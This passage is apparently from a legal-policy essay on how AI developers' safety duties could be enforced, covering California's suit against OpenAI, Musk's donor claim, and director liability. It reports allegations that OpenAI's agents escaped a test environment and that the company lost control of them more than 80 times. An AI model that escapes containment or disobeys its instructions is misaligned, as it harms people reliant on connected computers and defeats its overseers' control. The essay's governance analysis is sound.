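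Attorneys general also have other interests to protect. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The first commitment in Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI is that the company will keep its headquarters in California. That is a reasonable goal for a Californian official, but it does nothing for people in Kenya or Brazil, who are equally part of humanity.

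### If OpenAI breaks the 2025 agreement

The California Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit are the only parties to the memorandum, and the Superior Court in San Francisco decides any dispute between them. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to use ordinary remedies, most likely a declaration that OpenAI had broken a term and an order to comply. An order would work well for a clear obligation, such as publishing the annual report or keeping the Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit. Damages would make little sense, because California would lose no money if the committee were stripped of its powers.

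The attorney general gets information and time from the memorandum more than he gets control. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior PBC managers four times. He must have 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the PBC's directors or significantly weakens its special shares
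- a move of either headquarters out of California.

He can hire experts to study these proposals at the nonprofit's expense, but he can't veto them. If he objects, he has 21 days to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

He might also try to reopen the restructuring. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing important, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI misled him in 2025, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. That argument is much weaker if OpenAI told the truth then and broke its commitments later. Either way, a judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring now that thousands of investors and employees own shares, and would probably order OpenAI to do what it had promised instead. Ending the agreement takes the written consent of both sides, so OpenAI can't do it alone.

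If OpenAI broke its similar commitments to Delaware, Attorney General Kathy Jennings's best claim would probably be that the foundation's directors had neglected their charitable duties. She could bring that claim on the beneficiaries' behalf without proving that her statement was a contract.

### California v. OpenAI

Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but under different laws. His office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena in September. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does" (placeholders that let the state add defendants later), but no directors.

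The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

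The state makes two claims in the lawsuit. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled the public. The second is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to everyone who relies on connected computers outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

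Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum or of the foundation's charitable duties, probably because the chosen claims are easier to prove. The state needs evidence of what OpenAI told the public and how it ran its tests, not of what directors were thinking when they made a safety decision. Bonta accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth before safety, but he can win without showing that any director shared that priority.

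He wants the court to order new practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. It would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, but $5 billion if each of a million Californians misled by a safety claim counted that way.

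The order is likely to matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor every dangerous test, or to stop such tests until it has better safeguards. That would achieve much of what a priority duty is for, without anyone having to find out why the directors acted as they did.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for detecting agents that don't follow their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

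Other states can use similar laws. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and the Florida Attorney General has sued the same two OpenAI entities under Florida's consumer protection law. These laws apply whether or not a company has a nonprofit parent, so a state could also use them against Anthropic. Private citizens can sue in far fewer situations. They must have lost money or property to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, and they must have suffered a special injury of their own to sue over a public nuisance. Hugging Face might meet both tests, but someone who is only worried about another escape would not.

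### Elon Musk's claim as a donor

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that year, the state's supreme court let trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" sue too, partly because one official can't watch every charity. *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005) extended this right to a donor that had paid for a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university had not appointed anyone who met the donor's conditions.

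Musk tried to use this rule against OpenAI. He had given its nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he said he gave it on the condition that the organization remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for turning the charity into a business, and he later added Microsoft for helping them. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound.

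In 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her view that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up". Musk also asked California's attorney general to join his lawsuit. The office replied that it did not see how his action served the public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

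Musk did better in January 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers held in the U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he could sue both as the donor and as someone with a special interest. OpenAI had argued that he gave up his rights by donating through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money once a donor pays it in. She disagreed, because accepting that argument would make a great many charitable gifts much harder to enforce. She left the question of whether Musk had attached his two conditions for trial.

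Both sides had evidence. After Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes in 2017 that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". But Altman sent Musk the draft terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018, and Musk did not reply.

Three of Musk's claims went to trial on 27 April 2026: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting against Microsoft. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late on the first two, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, and the jury found that any harm to Musk came before those dates. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable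 trust claim. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the verdict form instructed them to stop once they found that Musk had sued too late.

The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict immediately and confirmed it in an order two days later. She told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to the German broadcaster DW. That will make an appeal difficult, because higher courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Law professor Shari Diamond explains in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict formally has "no standing" on appeal. Musk would therefore have to challenge the judge's own conclusions.

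Musk immediately promised to appeal. Other parts of the case, mainly about competition law, were still pending, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the case up to 10 August, reports that she had not yet granted it and that he had not filed a notice of appeal.

The January ruling helps other donors, although it does not bind other judges. It would do much less for people worried about safety, because a donor enforces the conditions of a gift, which may have nothing to do with safety. Musk's demand for open-source technology could even make AI less safe, since a developer can't take back a dangerous model once anyone can download it. Donors can also have their own reasons to sue. Musk, for example, runs a competitor, and in 2025 he led a group of investors who tried to buy the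 nonprofit's assets for $97 billion.

The time limit for suing can be hard to meet when a company changes gradually. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed this way and that he could not have known how much until 2023. Many failures to put safety first would also happen through a series of small decisions. Someone who sues after the first decision will have little evidence, but waiting for more could mean missing the deadline. If a duty is meant to protect outsiders, the time limit for enforcing it should start only when the company publishes the relevant facts.

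### Contracts that name outsiders

A person who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties intended to give that person a right. American courts distinguish these intended beneficiaries from incidental ones, who would merely benefit if the contract were carried out. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had taken federal money and promised to train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles. Local residents sued, alleging that the companies had failed to do so. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not enforce the contracts, although the jobs were for people like them.

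A member of the public who tried to enforce OpenAI's memorandum would have an even weaker case, because the memorandum's benefits are spread across all of humanity and one clause limits its terms to the two parties.

But this is also the easiest obstacle to remove, because the parties can write a different clause. OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC could amend their contract on the Safety and Security Committee's right of approval. The amended contract could name, say, a university institute as an intended beneficiary with the right to ask a court for an order if the PBC bypassed the committee. The institute would not need to prove a financial loss or buy any shares. The UK's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 would allow the same thing, because it lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly says so.

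The drawback is that OpenAI would choose its own critic and could pick a friendly institute. The two parties could also delete the clause when a dispute seemed likely, unless the contract prevented it.

### Potential victims as creditors

Insolvency is the one situation in which company law already shifts directors' attention from shareholders to outsiders. When a company can't pay its debts, shareholders have little left to lose, so they may want the directors to gamble with money that effectively belongs to the creditors. A frontier developer's shareholders have a similar incentive even when business is good, since most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. This similarity is an argument for treating potential victims as a kind of creditor.

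Creditors of a Delaware company cannot sue its directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty. The Delaware Supreme Court held this in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), in which a creditor of Clearwire, a wireless company that was running out of money, sued directors whom Goldman Sachs had put on its board. Once a company is insolvent, creditors can bring a derivative suit on its behalf, but any money recovered goes to the company. They cannot bring a derivative suit while the company is only close to insolvency.

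The leading British case is closer to an AI disaster because it began with pollution. A company called AWA faced an uncertain bill for cleaning up a river in Wisconsin. In May 2009, while still solvent, it paid a dividend of €135 million to its parent, Sequana. The clean-up cost more than AWA had expected, and the company went into insolvent administration in 2018. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court agreed that directors must consider creditors' interests when the company is insolvent or nearly so, or when an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Creditors' interests count for more as the company's position gets worse, and come first once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable. But the judges held that a real risk of insolvency later does not trigger this duty, so AWA's directors had not breached it.

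That ruling would defeat most claims about AI risk. In the earlier example, the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. That risk is terrible for the public, but it doesn't make insolvency probable, so the directors' duty would not change before the release. The duty would change after a disaster, but by then the victims would be creditors of a company that could not pay them. The creditor cases show that judges can handle a duty whose priorities change at a threshold, but they don't give anyone a way to enforce such a duty before the harm occurs.

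### Shareholders with a cause

Campaigners can buy shares and go to court as shareholders. ClientEarth, an environmental charity, owned 27 shares in Shell when it brought a derivative claim against the company's 11 directors in 2023. It argued that their climate plans breached their duties to promote the company's success and to act with reasonable care, and asked the High Court in London to order them to adopt a better strategy.

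A shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a claim like this, and Mr Justice Trower refused it twice, first on the papers and then after a hearing. He found that ClientEarth had not shown that Shell's plan was outside the range of reasonable decisions, because directors have to weigh many considerations and there was no agreed method for cutting emissions. The order it wanted was also too vague to enforce. He inferred from ClientEarth's tiny shareholding that it was pursuing its own policy aims rather than the interests of Shell's members as a whole. Larger investors had written in support, but they held well under 1 per cent of the company.

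An AI safety group that bought a few shares would face the same difficulties, and in a Delaware PBC it would also have to meet the ownership threshold. The first two difficulties would be easier to overcome if the charter set a maximum level of risk. The judge would then only have to decide whether the directors had approved a release above that limit, a much narrower question than whether Shell had a good climate strategy.

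Large pension funds look like better plaintiffs because they own shares in thousands of companies and would lose heavily if one developer damaged the whole economy, but a Delaware court has rejected a similar claim. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder of Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that its products harmed investors' other holdings. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company and don't have to protect the rest of their portfolios.

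### Choosing a representative for the public

Legislators could fill the gap by deciding in advance who may sue on the public's behalf. They would have to avoid three dangers: too many weak lawsuits, a claimant who serves a political party or government, and a claimant who never sues.

One option is a public guardian, an official whose only job is to represent people outside the company. Unlike an attorney general, a guardian would not have to worry about the state's tax revenue. A single office with a limited budget is also unlikely to bring many hopeless cases. But whoever appoints the guardian could choose an ally of the industry or an enemy of one company. A long, non-renewable term would reduce that risk, as would giving several institutions a say in the appointment. Inaction is harder to prevent, because a guardian who deals with the same four or five developers for years may come to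 share their views.

A regulator could instead have the right to bring a derivative suit. Britain already has a small-scale version in the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, which oversees businesses set up to benefit a community. It can bring proceedings in a company's name and in some cases appoint or remove its directors. An AI regulator would have technical staff and could see confidential test results, so it would be less likely than a campaign group to misunderstand a risk. However, a government could threaten a lawsuit to get something unrelated from a developer, such as help with surveillance, and a regulator that had approved a model would be embarrassed to sue the directors for releasing it.

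Under the European Union's 2020 directive on representative actions, governments designate organisations that may sue on behalf of consumers. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be a nonprofit, have been publicly active for at least 12 months, be independent of commercial interests and disclose how it is funded. A similar system for AI safety would deal best with inaction, because if one organisation did not sue, another could. It would also produce the most lawsuits, and a government could withdraw the designation of groups that criticised it unless they had a right to appeal.

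I think it would work best to let certified bodies sue as a backup to a regulator. Under the US Clean Water Act, a citizen affected by pollution can sue the polluter, but must usually give 60 days' notice first and can't go ahead if the government is already diligently prosecuting the case. Under a similar rule, a certified safety body could tell the regulator about a suspected breach and sue only if the regulator did nothing. The rule would need a shorter notice period for emergencies, since a developer can release a model long before 60 days are up.

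Judges would also need a question they are able to decide. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, suggests in Fortune that courts should review how AI companies make safety decisions, much as they review how a board sold a company. They would check whether the company took expert advice, gave reasons, made someone responsible and audited the results. Judges would not have to settle technical disputes, but a board could follow a careful process and still choose profit over safety. I would therefore also let the body sue when directors exceed a fixed risk limit, bypass a safety committee or fail to publish a required report.

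A certified body could easily enforce OpenAI's duty to publish an annual report. It would only have to show that the deadline had passed without one, and a judge could order publication within a month. Proving that directors had secretly considered revenue when they approved a model would be far harder, because the body would need the minutes and the test results. Without a right to see such documents, perhaps through an independent expert bound to keep trade secrets, it could enforce simple duties like reporting but hardly ever the most important one, which is to keep revenue out of decisions about approving models.

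## Can directors be made to pay personally?

Even if a shareholder obtained the minutes and proved that a board ignored the danger of a new model, the directors would probably pay nothing themselves. Delaware law allows a company to free its directors from damages for carelessness, pay their legal costs and insure them against most of what is left. Directors who act in bad faith lose some of this protection, but insurers usually pay anyway. Banking and food law contain harsher rules, though regulators and prosecutors have very rarely used the harshest of them. The prospect of having to return their pay for breaking a clear safety rule would probably influence directors more than the prospect of damages after a disaster.

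### Following a claim for damages

Imagine that an AI developer releases a model after hurried tests. The model breaks into other companies' computers, and the developer pays those companies $800 million. A shareholder then brings a derivative suit to make the directors repay the money to the developer.

The directors' first defense would be the company's charter. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for certain breaches of duty. The clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law, unlawful dividends or an improper personal benefit. If the directors were careless but honest, the clause ends the claim for damages, however large the loss, though a judge could still order them to act differently.

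Delaware passed this law after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors were grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. *Cooking Caremark?*, an article on the *Louisiana Law Review*'s website, links the law to a perceived crisis in the market for directors' insurance and to fears that companies would struggle to find directors.

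The next protection is indemnification, in which the company pays a director's costs. Under section 145, set out in the Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), the company can pay the director's legal costs, settlement and damages if an outsider sues. In a derivative suit it can pay only legal costs, since otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. In both cases, the director must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. A director who loses a derivative suit needs a judge's permission to recover even legal costs.

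Insurance covers most of the liabilities that a company may not pay for its directors itself. Section 145(g) lets the company buy this insurance. Troutman (2017), a law firm, describes the Side A part of a policy as covering directors when the company can't or won't pay for them, for instance because it is insolvent. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud and illegal profits, but only after a final judgment. A shareholder who proves either at trial may therefore lose access to the insurer's money, which gives both sides a strong reason to settle.

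A company can even own the insurer. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance* (2022) explains that Delaware now expressly allows such "captive" insurance, including for claims that the company could not indemnify. The policy must exclude illegal profits, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of the law, but these exclusions again apply only after a final judgment. If the company settles a derivative suit, it must tell the shareholders that its captive insurer will pay.

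| Who might pay | Director was careless but honest | Director acted in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because an exculpation clause ends a shareholder's claim | Yes | No |
| The company, in a derivative suit | Legal costs only | No |
| The company, in a suit by outsiders | Costs, settlement and damages | No |
| The insurer | Yes, up to the policy's limit | Usually pays a settlement, but not after a final judgment of deliberate wrongdoing |

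### What a PBC charter can change

Directors of a public benefit corporation have extra protection. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, a failure to balance the three interests that the board must weigh does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or indemnification, provided the director had no conflict of interest. Even directors who never tried to balance the interests can therefore argue that an exculpation clause protects them.

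But the subsection ends with the words "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", so a charter can state that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty or an act of bad faith. Until 2020, directors had the subsection's protection only if the PBC's charter provided it.

Opting out would remove two of the three protections. The exculpation clause would no longer apply, and the company could not indemnify a director who had failed to act in good faith. The safe harbour for informed, disinterested decisions would remain, and the company could still buy insurance. An opt-out would therefore mainly expose the right directors to personal liability, those who never asked whether the company was endangering outsiders.

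A company could get a more precise result by rewriting the exculpation clause. The law lets a charter limit damages as well as eliminate them, so a developer could keep full protection for ordinary business mistakes but make directors liable for up to two years' pay if they carelessly approve a dangerous release. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents instead describe the board as protected from liability when it makes informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests.

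OpenAI's directors may be slightly more exposed to personal liability. Section 365(c) protects directors who fail to balance competing interests, but OpenAI's mission-only clause forbids balancing on safety issues. If directors knowingly put revenue first in a safety decision, a judge could find that they broke the charter in bad faith, and section 365(c) might not protect them. A shareholder suing them would still have to show that the company lost money, and a reckless release can be profitable if nothing goes wrong.

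### The duty to watch for danger

Directors can also act in bad faith by doing nothing. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors to refer patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they consciously ignore warnings from the one they have. Exculpation clauses don't cover either failure. But a clumsy system or a poor decision is not a breach.

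Shareholders almost always lost these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products on sale, stopped production and had to accept emergency investment on poor terms. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee or schedule for discussing food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the reports. Blue Bell argued that it had to follow food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court said this did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring a risk it called "mission critical", and let the case continue.

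Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, when she let shareholders proceed with a suit against its directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had no regular way of hearing about it. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) reports that she also found the directors had missed a "red flag". The first crash should have made them investigate, but according to the complaint they treated it largely as a public relations problem.

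The shareholders had built their case on the company's own documents. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) notes the importance of the right to inspect books and records before suing. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and the materials directors received. These would still show if a board never discussed safety, but might not show what a manager told a director in a private message.

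Boeing's directors settled a derivative lawsuit over the company's air crashes for $237.5 million in November 2021. The agreement, quoted in The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021), required the directors' insurers to pay the full amount and left the directors with no obligation to contribute. Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiffs' law firm, calls it the largest cash settlement of a *Caremark* claim in a Delaware court. But the crashes had cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company recovered little more than 1 per cent of its loss.

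The settlement money, less the lawyers' fees, went to Boeing, because directors owe the duty to the company. The families of the 346 people who died got none of it and had to bring their own claims against Boeing. They may have benefited as air passengers from the settlement's other terms. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*, Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation or safety experience and to give employees a way to raise concerns.

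### Whether AI safety is mission critical

Safety looks at least as central to a frontier AI developer as it was to Blue Bell. A developer's main product is its models, and a model that attacked its users or helped someone build a weapon could destroy the business. Anthropic's listing documents contain about 94 pages of risk warnings, including one about a "catastrophic AI-related incident", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Directors who approve that warning can hardly claim they didn't know safety mattered.

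The better argument for the directors is that ice cream and aircraft had detailed safety laws, while AI mostly does not. Delaware judges have used *Caremark* mainly to make directors stop a company from breaking the law, and have been reluctant to punish them for misjudging business risks. Shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds after hackers put malicious code into its software, which thousands of organisations used. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the suit, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let SolarWinds break the law.

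This defence is getting weaker as states pass AI laws. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a board that knowingly let its company ignore the framework would be letting it break the law. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could also weaken the defence, because the state alleges that OpenAI's testing was unlawful. Attorney General Rob Bonta has used the language of oversight claims, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

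Still, a shareholder would have trouble using those facts against OpenAI's directors. A judge would want evidence that the directors, and not only employees, saw the warnings and deliberately did nothing. The shareholder also couldn't easily claim that no reporting system existed, since OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report on KSL.com. Directors who paid no attention to safety would breach the *Caremark* duty, but these boards would probably meet it even if their committees were too timid.

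A small shareholder in a PBC could probably bring a *Caremark* suit, because the 2 per cent threshold applies to suits over the balancing duty and a *Caremark* suit enforces directors' duty of loyalty to the company. For the same reason, section 365(c) should not protect directors who consciously ignored warnings, although they would certainly argue that it does.

Senior managers may be easier to hold liable than directors. Corporate Board Member's *D&O Coverage* describes a ruling that let McDonald's shareholders sue a former executive for failing to look into sexual misconduct. The ruling confirmed that officers have oversight duties too. An exculpation clause can't protect officers in a derivative suit, even if they were merely careless. An AI developer's chief executive who carelessly approved a dangerous test could therefore be liable for gross negligence even if the directors were not.

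### How often directors have paid

Black, Cheffins and Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), looked for every case since 1980 in which outside directors (those who are not also managers) of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. They found thirteen cases in 25 years, and only one, *Van Gorkom*, had gone through a trial. Ten concerned failures of oversight, and most of those would not recur at a company with good modern insurance.

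The two largest payments followed enormous accounting frauds. Twelve outside directors of WorldCom paid $24.75 million in 2005, about $2 million each, and ten from Enron paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million in a suit under the federal pensions law. Nobody had shown that these directors knowingly took part in the frauds. The lead investor in the WorldCom case had insisted on personal payments to send a message to other boards.

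Black and colleagues call the conditions under which directors pay personally a "perfect storm". In these cases, the company is insolvent and the likely damages exceed what it and its insurers can pay. Investors have a strong claim under US federal securities law, usually because of false statements in the documents used to sell shares. And the directors most at fault, or the other defendants, are rich enough to be worth pursuing. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a companion study of several countries, found that the legal rules differ greatly but directors rarely pay in any of them.

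Later evidence points the same way. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?*, found that even managers rarely contribute to settlements, including those whom the US securities regulator had seriously penalised for the same misconduct. In April 2026 a judge approved a $190 million settlement of claims that Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta directors had failed to stop violations of Facebook users' privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay the settlement and that the shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion. According to the article, this was the first *Caremark* case to reach trial, and it settled after a day of testimony.

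An AI disaster could create some of the conditions in which directors have to pay personally. It could easily bankrupt a developer, and Anthropic has warned that the damage might be too large to insure. Anthropic has also just sold $81.3 billion of shares, and its directors can be liable if the sale documents contained false statements. But they would owe the money to misled investors, and people hurt by the disaster would need another claim. The documents' long list of warnings also makes it harder to prove that investors were misled.

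### When the threat changes a decision

Even a director with no insurance might have little reason to delay a dangerous model. In the earlier example, releasing the model immediately raised the chance of a disaster by 9 in 10,000. If a delay cost $500 million, immediate release would leave the company $410 million better off on average, after subtracting its own expected losses from a disaster.

Take a director who owns $10 million of shares in the $100 billion developer, or 0.01 per cent. She also has $10 million of other property and expects to earn $2 million in fees over the next few years. Assume that a disaster would bankrupt the company and, without insurance, cost her everything she owns:

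- Her shares gain 0.0001 × $410 million = $41,000 from a release.
- The extra risk to her fees costs her 0.0009 × $2 million = $1,800.
- The extra risk to her other property costs her 0.0009 × $10 million = $9,000.

If she thinks only of her own money, she releases the model. Her liability would have to be several times larger to change her mind, and she couldn't pay that much. A director with the same property and fees but less than about $440,000 of shares would wait even with full insurance, because her fees are at risk. A director with more than about $2.6 million of shares would release even without insurance. Personal liability changes the decision only for directors between those two figures. If victims had a 1 in 10 chance of making a director pay, the upper figure would fall to about $660,000.

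Her fees could also give her a reason to vote for release. If she thought that voting to delay carried a 10 per cent chance of losing her seat, her expected loss would be $200,000, far more than any of the other amounts. So whoever reappoints her probably influences her more than the courts do.

A penalty for breaking a rule would work better because directors would owe it even if no disaster happened. Suppose the penalty were $1 million for approving a release above a fixed level of risk. The fully insured director gains $39,200 by releasing the model, so she would wait if she thought the chance of having to pay was more than about 4 per cent. If the delay cost $2 billion, that threshold would rise to about 19 per cent. Real directors also care about their reputations and other people's lives, which makes many of them more careful than this arithmetic suggests.

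### Bankers and food executives

Banking law treats senior people more harshly because a failing bank, like a dangerous AI model, can hurt many people who never dealt with it. Since March 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has made banks record which senior person is responsible for each part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in someone's area, regulators can fine or ban that person for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. They have not done so often. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

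The UK also has a criminal offence for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk, behaved far below the standard reasonably expected, and caused the failure. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted since the offence came into force in 2016. An equivalent offence for AI directors would have the same weakness as ordinary damages, because it would apply only after the disaster.

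American bank directors are more likely to face a claim. When an insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over as receiver and can sue former directors and officers for gross negligence, even if the bank's charter has a clause exempting them from liability. It brought claims in about a quarter of the bank failures between 1985 and 1992, and filed more than 100 lawsuits after the 2008 crisis. In January 2025 it sued 17 former directors and officers of Silicon Valley Bank.

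Individuals usually pay much less than the amount lost. The FDIC blamed Michael Perry, the former chief executive of IndyMac, for about $600 million of losses. He settled in 2012 by paying $1 million himself, and the FDIC could seek another $11 million from insurers. The FDIC is still a useful model for AI because, as a failed bank's receiver, it is a well-funded plaintiff with access to the bank's files and a duty to recover money. No such receiver would exist after an AI disaster unless a legislature created one.

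Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, an executive commits a misdemeanour by failing to prevent a violation that he or she had the authority to prevent. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive knew of the violation. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about a supermarket chain's rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly. The chief executive in *Park* paid a fine of only $250, but later penalties have been heavier. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, received three-month prison sentences over a 2010 salmonella outbreak. Blue Bell's former chief executive pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2023 and paid $100,000, after a jury had failed to agree on more serious charges.

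This doctrine suits safety better than the British offence, since prosecutors can act when they find the rats, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. But it would be much less fair to an AI executive, because experts still disagree about which AI tests are good enough, whereas a food executive knows that a warehouse must not contain rats. It would make sense to apply strict liability only to obvious failures, such as running a dangerous test with the required monitoring switched off.

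### Too much caution and too few directors

Harsh liability could make a board reject models that would do more good than harm. Victims of a disaster would blame the directors who released the model, but patients who died waiting for a treatment it might have found would never know whom to blame. A director with few shares would therefore have a strong incentive to delay, even in the earlier case where waiting cost society $1.1 billion more than it saved. This is a good reason to penalize directors only for exceeding a limit that the company sets in advance, and to leave decisions below it to their judgment.

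Liability may also drive away the people a safety-minded board most needs. Black and colleagues note that fear of being sued has long been a leading reason candidates turn down board seats, although the real risk is very low. An academic expert on AI safety who owns no shares would be risking a house and a pension for little gain. A founder with billions of dollars in stock would accept the seat anyway, so the wrong sort of liability could leave a board with more people who profit from a release.

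However, directors exaggerate their risk of having to pay, so a rule may influence them even if it is rarely enforced. Lawsuits also take up directors' time and damage their reputations, even when they pay nothing. Boeing's directors, for example, paid nothing but had to answer embarrassing questions. American banks still find directors even though the FDIC can sue them if the bank fails. These points support some personal liability, but not unlimited damages for honest mistakes.

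The most likely side effect is more paperwork, because since *Marchand* a board can protect itself by creating a safety committee, putting safety on every agenda and keeping careful minutes. Much of this is useful. Blue Bell's directors might have acted if someone had shown them the listeria results. But a board can also fill its minutes with reassuring presentations, and lawyers may advise managers to keep awkward findings out of board papers. Letting safety staff report to the committee without managers in the room would help more than keeping longer minutes.

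### Taking back pay and banning directors

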